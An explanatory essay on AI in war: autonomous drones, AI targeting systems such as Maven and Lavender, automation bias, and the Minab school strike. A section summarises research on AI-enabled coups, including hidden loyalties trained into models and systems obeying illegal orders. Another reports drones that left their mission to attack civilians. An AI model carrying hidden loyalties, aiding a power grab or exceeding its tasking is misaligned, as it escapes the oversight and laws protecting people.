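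Physical defences should become outdated more slowly. Ukrainians have hung nets over roads near the front that stop or entangle a drone however the pilot controls it. Ukraine has also formed anti-drone police units that guard farmers in their fields and crews repairing power lines, and try to bring down approaching drones. Bell called their results mixed, and two officers had recently been injured. Nets and patrols can only cover certain roads and fields, which leaves the rest of a 30-kilometre strip unprotected.

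Ukraine does far better against long-range drones. On the night in June, about 95 per cent failed to strike a target, though missiles and drones killed at least 22 civilians despite shelters and hours of sirens. The number that gets through grows with the number launched. If the failure rate stayed at 95 per cent, 1,300 drones would produce about 65 hits instead of 33, and the defenders would have to stop 97.5 per cent to keep hits at 33.

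Defending against drones takes a working state, with radar, trained crews, money for interceptors and allies who send more. Sudan's army, a weaker defender, has been unable to stop drone strikes on El Obeid, a city it holds in the Kordofan region. The BBC's *Fears of a massacre in this city on the front line* (2026) reports that ACLED counted 27 strikes there in June 2026, the highest monthly total of the war. After a full state collapse there might be no national air defence, while drones could still arrive from foreign patrons or from the civilian market, where Mexican cartels already buy them. Each militia would then defend its own headquarters, and most civilians would have no warning except the sound of the drones.

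## Autonomous weapons and the need for willing soldiers

The drone pilots who hunted cars around Kherson had to look at each victim and decide to attack. An autonomous drone takes that decision away from the pilot, so a commander needs fewer people who are willing to kill. Published reports attribute only about five deaths to such drones. The worry rests mainly on past cases in which soldiers refused to fire, and on how fast armies are moving towards weapons that need fewer soldiers.

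### How a drone finds its own target

A typical autonomous drone carries a video camera and a small computer such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars. Before launch, the crew loads it with pictures of the terrain along its route and with a neural network, a program trained on labelled images of objects such as trucks or fuel tanks.

In flight, the software compares the camera's view with the stored pictures to locate the drone, so it doesn't need satellite navigation. Near the target area, the neural network scans each video frame for objects that resemble its training images and gives each one a label and a score for how closely it matches. Rules the programmers wrote in advance determine which object to attack, such as the best-scoring fuel tank inside a set area. The software then steers the drone to keep that object in the middle of the picture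 until the drone hits it.

Russia's V2U attack drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free neural network that civilian programmers also use, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

On most drones with AI on board, a pilot still picks the target and the software flies only the last stretch, so they are not autonomous weapons. Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aeroplane, homes in on whatever high-contrast moving object the pilot has locked onto, without needing to recognise what it is. Russian crews launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

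Armies want software that can fly a drone's final approach mainly because of jamming. A portable jammer can cut a pilot's radio link when the drone is 200 to 300 metres away, in the last seconds of the attack. A hill or a row of houses can also block the signal. Soldiers and manufacturers interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that 10 to 20 per cent of ordinary strikes succeed, compared with 70 to 80 per cent when software flies the final approach. A crew that once used eight or nine drones per target then needs one or two, and can learn the system in a day or less. Some interviewees sell the software, and they count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so the gain may be smaller than reported.

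That software doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. Only a drone that can search for targets itself is useful then. V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Nobody can jam such a drone or call it off if a bus pulls up beside the truck it is targeting.

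### The first documented deaths

A UN report in 2021 suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked people autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed a death. In 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, became the first person on an attacking side to publicly claim a kill by an autonomous weapon. He said it happened in a test about two years earlier, near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

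Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began searching for targets, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report. The crews had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for this is thin. Every account goes back to one interview Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* notes that an army unit carried out the test and that he was not present. There is no video of the attack, and on an active front other weapons could have killed the men whom the piloted drones found. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living, so he may have a commercial interest in the claim. In favour of his account, he was describing something that breaks the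 rules of Ukraine's defence ministry, which require a person to confirm the target, and he said the army had never used the method more widely.

There is better evidence for a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded by a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage but no antennas. The software was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could see which kinds of object it was meant to attack. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was to find the propane tanks by itself. The drone failed to steer round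 a building and exploded near people sheltering there.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But the reporters had photographed the modules in two other drones, and the published pictures don't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story. Still, the missing antennas and the radio silence are hard to explain if someone was flying the drones remotely.

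Drones that search autonomously can also attack targets that nobody planned. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2U drones detected a cluster of vehicles and civilians, left their programmed mission, circled the cluster and attacked.

Five deaths are few compared with the 89 civilians whom short-range drones killed in Ukraine in June 2026 alone, and there is no sign yet that autonomy has raised the toll of any war. People are also adapting to it. The Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (24ur) describes how residents of Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to confuse the cameras. In the same report, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner notes that a human pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment. Pilots around Kherson often did neither, so losing the mercy of individual pilots may not lead to many more deaths, and refusals by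 whole units have mattered more.

### When soldiers refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready to stop them. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. The conductor Kurt Masur and several local party officials issued a public appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief could not get a clear order from Berlin and pulled his forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The march ended without a crackdown partly because some men refused to take part and partly because leaders hesitated. The two reinforced each other, because a leader who doubts that his men will fire is less likely to order them to.

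In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Moscow parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. But a government with a large army can usually find other soldiers when some refuse. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other units went in and killed at least hundreds of people, and a court later sent Xu to prison.

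*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or end an occupation. It found that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times likelier to succeed if they won over part of the security forces. This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio. If 30 per cent of campaigns succeeded without defections, for example, it would imply that about 95 per cent succeeded with them.

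That probably exaggerates what defections achieve, since soldiers also abandon governments they expect to fall. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024 with help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah.

Soldiers' refusal has been a weaker check on massacres than on the suppression of mass protest. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, whose German police battalion had orders to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów, told his men that any of the older ones who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen of some 500 did so at first, according to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992). More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day. Soldiers seem more willing to refuse when the victims are a crowd of their fellow citizens, when cameras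 or foreigners are watching, and when the government looks weak. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove a larger obstacle for a ruler facing mass protest than for one whose followers already hate the victims.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that ordinary people gained political power in the age of mass armies because rulers needed them to fight. If factories can make effective weapons regardless of what people think of the government, that bargaining power shrinks, and "robot soldiers" will carry out orders that human soldiers would balk at. The essay compares this to the old imperial practice of recruiting police from one ethnic group to control another. The historical argument is shaky, and one commenter asked why longbows and pikes, which had beaten mounted knights by about 1500, had not brought democracy.

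Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most developed version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They start from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and officials to run the ministries. AI that could do this work as well as people would end that dependence.

They describe three ways in which a small group could exploit that. A head of state could deploy military and government systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might then spread to later models and into the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into enemy networks. The force need not be large, since coups have succeeded with a few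 battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

The paper is about AI that can replace skilled officers and officials, which would be far more capable than a drone that recognises propane tanks. It also assumes that the plotters can control such systems reliably. Developers could instead build systems to refuse, as Davidson and his colleagues recommend. They want companies to train models not to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier can subvert the whole force. Automated units can all follow an instruction in the same way, which a human army cannot do, so automation could make refusal either more reliable or impossible, depending on who writes the rules and who can change them.

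Today's drones can already reduce the number of fighters needed for a smaller seizure of power. A militia in a collapsed state is limited by how many fighters it can pay and keep loyal. If each strike takes one or two drones rather than eight or nine, and a recruit can learn the job in a day, a faction can do more harm with the people it has and replace those who leave.

### The people drones still need

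Drones reduce the number of people who have to face the victims, but they still depend on many other people. CSIS reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, although that figure includes civilian work. Pro-war volunteers have opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Engineers must also keep collecting new images and retraining the software, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

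Russian drones rely on foreign parts to run AI. CSIS identified 705 components in the drones that help to do this, and companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them, including 57 per cent of the processors. Outsiders could in principle stop production by cutting off the supply, but sanctions have not done so. Ukrainian intelligence found a Russian cruise missile containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin module made in March 2025, well after the main Western export restrictions began. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with them.

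All these people can refuse too, but their refusal takes longer to have an effect. The Leipzig police had to be willing to fire on a particular evening. If drone factory workers walked out that evening, they would stop next month's drones, but the commander could still launch every drone in the depot. Workers who solder circuit boards may also not know where the drones will go. Dependence on factories and suppliers is therefore a good check on a long war but a poor one on a coup or massacre that is over in a few days.

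Drones also can't search a house, guard a port or persuade anyone to go back to work, all of which a government needs after it has killed its opponents. One commenter on the forum essay wrote that no number of robots could hold a mine against a hostile population unless their owner was prepared to kill or expel everybody. Another replied that this willingness looked like the crux. The first commenter's point is reassuring where rulers depend on taxes and labour, but much less so where armed groups live on oil or gold, or want the land without its people.

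### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Since at least 2017, when the Future of Life Institute released its film about "slaughterbots", campaigners have warned that large swarms of small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction. *'Ministar dronova' mijenja pravila ratovanja*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons while he was Ukraine's defence minister, meaning that they would protect the countries that have them.

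The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of a drone attack that causes 100,000 casualties. If each killer drone costs $100 and half of them succeed, the attack requires 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $40 million.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argued that drone swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, which they defined as a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They noted that estimates of the cost of a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, so a swarm would not save money for a state that could already build a nuclear weapon. They also cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.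 Shops were selling around five million consumer drones a year, so there was spare industrial capacity, but it would have had to be converted to military production.

The war in Ukraine has made the point about production out of date. Ukraine's factories alone could make 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and Ukrainian officials set a target of about seven million drones for 2026. Janes was counting larger military aircraft, which explains part of the gap. The table shows how many drones a million deaths would take under three assumptions. The hit rates in the lower rows are the midpoints of the ranges that CSIS reported for drones with and without software guidance. The death rate of about 15 per cent is that of civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025.

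| Assumption | Deaths per 100 drones | Drones needed for a million deaths | Years of production at 4.5 million a year | Years at 7 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the drones each kill one person (Aguirre's rate, if every casualty dies) | 50 | 2 million | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 75% hit one person, and 15% of those hit die | 11 | 8.9 million | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 15% hit one person, and 15% of those hit die | 2 | 44 million | 9.9 | 6.3 |

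Factories are no longer the obstacle if the drones perform anywhere near as well as in the first two rows. The cost argument has held up better. An FPV drone at $400 with a $400 computer costs eight times as much as Aguirre's. At $1,600 each with delivery, 200,000 of them cost $320 million, at least six times the price of a North Korean warhead. But a warhead also needs a missile and a nuclear programme that few governments could build or hide, while drone parts are on general sale, so a government without nuclear weapons might consider $320 million cheap.

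Delivering the drones is harder than making them. An FPV drone flies about 30 kilometres, so the attacker must bring hundreds of thousands of them, with crews and launchers, close to every city on the list. Longer-range drones are bigger and more expensive, and few of Russia's got through on the June night described earlier. People would also take cover after the first wave, and none of the rows in the table accounts for that. Maas and colleagues cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that swarms could match the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs but not most modern nuclear weapons, which still seems about right.

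These obstacles largely disappear when a government attacks people inside its own territory. It already controls the ground around them, they have no air defences, and it can take years to kill them. Maas and colleagues list mass internal repression and genocide as possible exceptions to their conclusion that need further research. A government once needed many willing killers for such a campaign. Kemp's figure of 3 per cent implies that roughly 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide.

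### Attempts to set limits

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts who draft it will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one. Most governments in Geneva wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Delegates chose the word "develop" because some governments objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international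 'killer robots' pact*.

Even a binding text would be hard to apply to drones that fly out of contact with their operators. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article written before the conference, that the experts' existing draft relies on human control before and during an attack. Once a drone loses its link, humans control it only through the choices they made before launch. He argues that the operators at Zaporizhzhia chose a type of target but not a specific victim, so a court would struggle to prove that they intended the deaths. Others reply that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is already responsible for what it does. Violations would also be hard for inspectors to detect, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside. Investigators could identify the Zaporizhzhia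 drones as autonomous because they had no antennas and their code was not encrypted, but an army that wanted to hide a violation could easily change both.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had worked for the Pentagon since 2025 under contract terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no plans for either use and that a private company should not decide what the military may do. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence but that current models were too unreliable for them, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

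In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

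Anthropic's refusal resembles General Xu's more than the Alpha unit's. Its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses, though it accepted the wording about lawful purposes. A company also has a chance to refuse only if a government needs its model. The detection network that V2U reportedly runs is free to download, so the Russian engineers who built the drone did not have to ask anyone for it.

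## How AI turns sensor data into strikes

AI decision-support systems combine data and propose targets or actions for a human to approve, unlike the drones at Zaporizhzhia, which searched for targets on their own. Armies use these systems far more widely than autonomous weapons. Israel used several in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the United States used its Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Anthropic's model Claude, the subject of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, was running inside Maven at the time. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

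These systems can change both how many strikes an army carries out and how many civilians die in each, but their makers and critics tend to discuss only one of the two.

### The steps from sensor to strike

Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications. It then works out which records concern the same place or object, a step called fusion. For example, a truck in a drone video, a radar return and a radio signal from the same field become one entry on a map. Analysts used to do this by moving between separate programs, and much of Maven's speed comes from sparing them that work.

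The software then scores each object or person by how closely it resembles known targets. Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) looks for buildings to bomb, while its Lavender system rates people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is the main account of that system and drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the rating, as did changing phones often.

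High-scoring entries become nominations. Maven adds coordinates, recommends a weapon and ranks the targets by importance, while Claude helps with the ranking and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A third Israeli program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted officers when they went home, often to their families, The Conversation reports.

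A person then has to approve the strike. In the American system, analysts check the target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, signs off on it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that humans would always make the final decision, and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

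After a strike, analysts assess the damage in stages. In the first two, they check basic facts such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened. Only this stage is likely to reveal that the target itself was wrong, so an army that skips it can repeat the mistake.

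### How many targets the software produces

In the best-known claim about Gospel, Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day. That would be a 730-fold increase, but no outsider has checked it. The two numbers may also count different things. The analysts who produced 50 targets a year were compiling detailed files, whereas a former intelligence officer described Gospel to +972 as "a mass assassination factory". The Israeli military describes Gospel's output as recommendations, which analysts compare with their own identification of the target.

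In early November 2023 the Israeli military said its targeting directorate had produced more than 12,000 targets in 27 days of war. That is about 440 a day, more than four times the rate Kochavi gave for Gospel. The total does not show how many came from software, because the army already had a stock of targets when the war began.

Fair Observer cites a reported figure of 13,000 American strikes on Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Better-sourced reports say that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but disagree about how many Maven supplied. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says that Maven generated hundreds of sets of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify points of interest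 for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Strike counts also can't be compared directly with target counts. By 11 March, for example, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran.

*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in Iran in four days, more than the campaign against ISIS hit in its first six months. ISIS is a poor comparison because it was an armed group with few fixed bases, whereas American planners had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out roughly 40,000 strikes in 43 days, over 900 a day, without AI of this kind. It had a huge air fleet and months to plan, and much of the Iraqi army was in open desert.

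Software therefore makes the most difference when an army has more bombs than targets. Israel's air force ran out of prepared targets in earlier Gaza wars, and the military set up its targeting directorate in 2019 partly to solve that problem. In such wars, a faster supply of targets allows more bombing, which can directly increase the number of people killed.

### Why a small error rate flags thousands of civilians

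Suppose an army scans a territory of 2.2 million people, about the population of Gaza, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Its software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. That is 27,000 fighters and 21,700 civilians, so about 45 per cent of the people it flags are civilians.

Only about one person in 73 is a fighter, so even a small error rate among everyone else puts many non-fighters on the list. The result also depends on the score at which the software adds someone. The table shows invented but plausible settings for the same territory.

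| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 60% of fighters, flags 0.1% of civilians | 18,000 | 2,170 | 11% |
| Middle: finds 90%, flags 1% | 27,000 | 21,700 | 45% |
| Loose: finds 95%, flags 3% | 28,500 | 65,100 | 70% |
| Middle, plus a human check that removes 80% of the civilians and 10% of the fighters | 24,300 | 4,340 | 15% |

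Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 1,500 fighters and 43,400 civilians to the list. A commander who asks for more names may not see how many of the added ones are civilians, since the software lists everyone in the same format. Abraham's sources said that officers in Gaza lowered the threshold when they were under pressure to find more targets, and that the lists then included police and civil defence workers.

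Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people, a figure that *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) repeats. Abraham's sources said it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. That is a share of the people marked, so it is comparable to the 45 per cent in the example, not the 1 per cent. It implies that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or roughly one in every 590 civilians. If the report is right, Lavender wrongly marked civilians at about a sixth of the imaginary classifier's rate.

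The true error rate may have been higher. Officers got the 10 per cent figure by checking a sample of several hundred names against the army's own intelligence, so the check would have missed any mistakes in that intelligence. The training data also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, according to one source. If Gaza had only 30,000 fighters, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 names, or 19 per cent, must have been wrong. Counting members of other armed groups, such as Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as fighters would lower that minimum.

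The Israeli military disputes the whole account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Outsiders have not seen the system. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree with one another, which is some evidence for them, but all of them reached the public through one journalist.

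Misidentification may have caused a minority of the deaths. The same officers said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The military also denied this. Under such a rule, a strike on a correctly identified man at home could kill his family and neighbours without anyone recording a mistake.

### What human approval adds

The last row of the table shows how much a careful human check can do. One officer quoted in the investigation (Longreads, 2024) spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each check took half an hour, 77 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in about a month. An army the size of Israel's could spare that many analysts, so the checks were short more because of its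 priorities than because it lacked staff.

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the events they had to respond to. Students with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events the aid missed, although their instruments showed those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent followed it even though their instruments contradicted it.

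Laboratory studies of students may not show how trained officers behave. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) came closer to military work by testing how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, although a short course might teach people just enough to trust the software too much.

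During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust it. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross points out that people rely on systems more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*). Soldiers are usually in this state when they pick targets in the first days of a war.

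### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had a playground, painted walls and its own website. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, still listed the building as a military site. Further reviews did not correct the error, and Senator Tim Kaine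 complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

Commanders could still have caught the error. The databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment. An American official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it.

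Nobody has shown that AI chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion. It noted that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that planners already knew. Later reporting suggested that the software played a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials who said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by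 late October.

These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake and left it in the database, and the software passed the false record on to staff who thought someone or something had checked it. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and the company all have reasons to blame one another, and most of the officials are anonymous.

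The error was harder to catch because the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. If one record in a hundred is wrong, an army that hits 1,000 targets in a day will hit about ten wrong ones, with no chance to learn from the first mistake.

### Whether better information spares civilians

Minab also supports the case for more AI. A program that compared the target list with online maps could have flagged the school for a human to check, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want such checks. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. The company now emphasises civilian protection when it promotes its software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

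The broader argument is that an army with poor information has to use more explosive over a wider area. American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945 and killed around 100,000 people, partly because they could not reliably hit individual factories. A force that knows which building holds the missiles, and when no one is inside, can destroy it with one bomb. But this works only if the sensors are accurate. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate Maven's current accuracy.

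Yemen is a rough test case because the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country's north, in two campaigns barely two months apart. The first ran through 2024 under President Biden, and the second, Operation Rough Rider, lasted 53 days in spring 2025 under President Trump. Different organisations' counts of the strikes and deaths vary widely.

| Who counted | Strikes under Biden | Civilians killed | Strikes in Rough Rider | Civilians killed |
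|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | Fewer than 339 | 21 | 339 | At least 238 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 930 | 5 | Not given | 208 |
| ACLED | Not given | Not given | 461 | 131 |
| Airwars | Not given | Not given | Not given | At least 224 |
| Pentagon | Not given | None acknowledged | Not given | 153 |

Mwatana, a Yemeni organisation, published its count of deaths through Brown University's Costs of War in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The figure of 930 strikes comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026), which summarises that report. ACLED's count appears in Yeni Yemen's *International Report*, and the count by Airwars, a British monitoring group, appears in Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*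 (2025).

On the Yemen Data Project's figures, deaths per strike rose by a factor of about 11.3 at most between the two campaigns. The project counted 21 deaths in fewer than 339 strikes in the first campaign, and 238 deaths in 339 strikes in the second. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden, which would make the rise roughly four- to sixfold, still a large change in so short a time. Using another organisation's count of 930 strikes for the first campaign gives a 31-fold rise, from about 2 deaths per 100 strikes to 70, but this combines counts from two different sources.

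New technology probably doesn't explain it. An American officer said in February 2024 that Maven had already helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen, so the military was using the software in the first campaign too. The choice of targets did change. Two attacks, on the Ras Isa fuel port and on a detention centre for African migrants, killed 148 of the 208 victims Mwatana counted. Finucane said that Trump was willing to bomb more densely populated areas and that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the detention centre. The army had also cut an office for reducing civilian harm from about 200 people to 11.

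Rules and target choice therefore probably explain most of the difference, though nobody can say exactly how much, because the pace of bombing changed at the same time. Better sensors would hardly have helped at the port, because a working fuel terminal obviously has workers in it. The first campaign is also the best evidence for the precision argument. Even by the higher count, a year of strikes killed 21 civilians, which suggests that accurate weapons and cautious commanders can keep the toll low.

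In Somalia, too, strikes and civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to American forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, when they would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total deaths level. But The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump had lifted, in parts of the country, a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, so these figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the looser rules.

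A proper comparison of strikes with and without AI would need a record of which strikes used it. The American military said publicly that Maven had helped choose targets in Iraq in February 2024, and later admitted that those strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When journalists and campaigners pressed the Pentagon about AI's role, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI in the strikes.

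## How population records and surveillance help killers find people

Software that rates almost every resident of a territory, as Israeli officers said Lavender did in Gaza, needs data on almost every resident. Most governments already hold such data because they collect taxes, pay soldiers and issue identity cards. Officials and occupying armies have repeatedly used these records to list people to deport or kill. The number of additional deaths that resulted is harder to establish, since killers can also rely on neighbours, informers and guesswork. Good information can even lower the death toll if it leads a government to target particular people instead of shelling a whole district.

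### From registration to arrest

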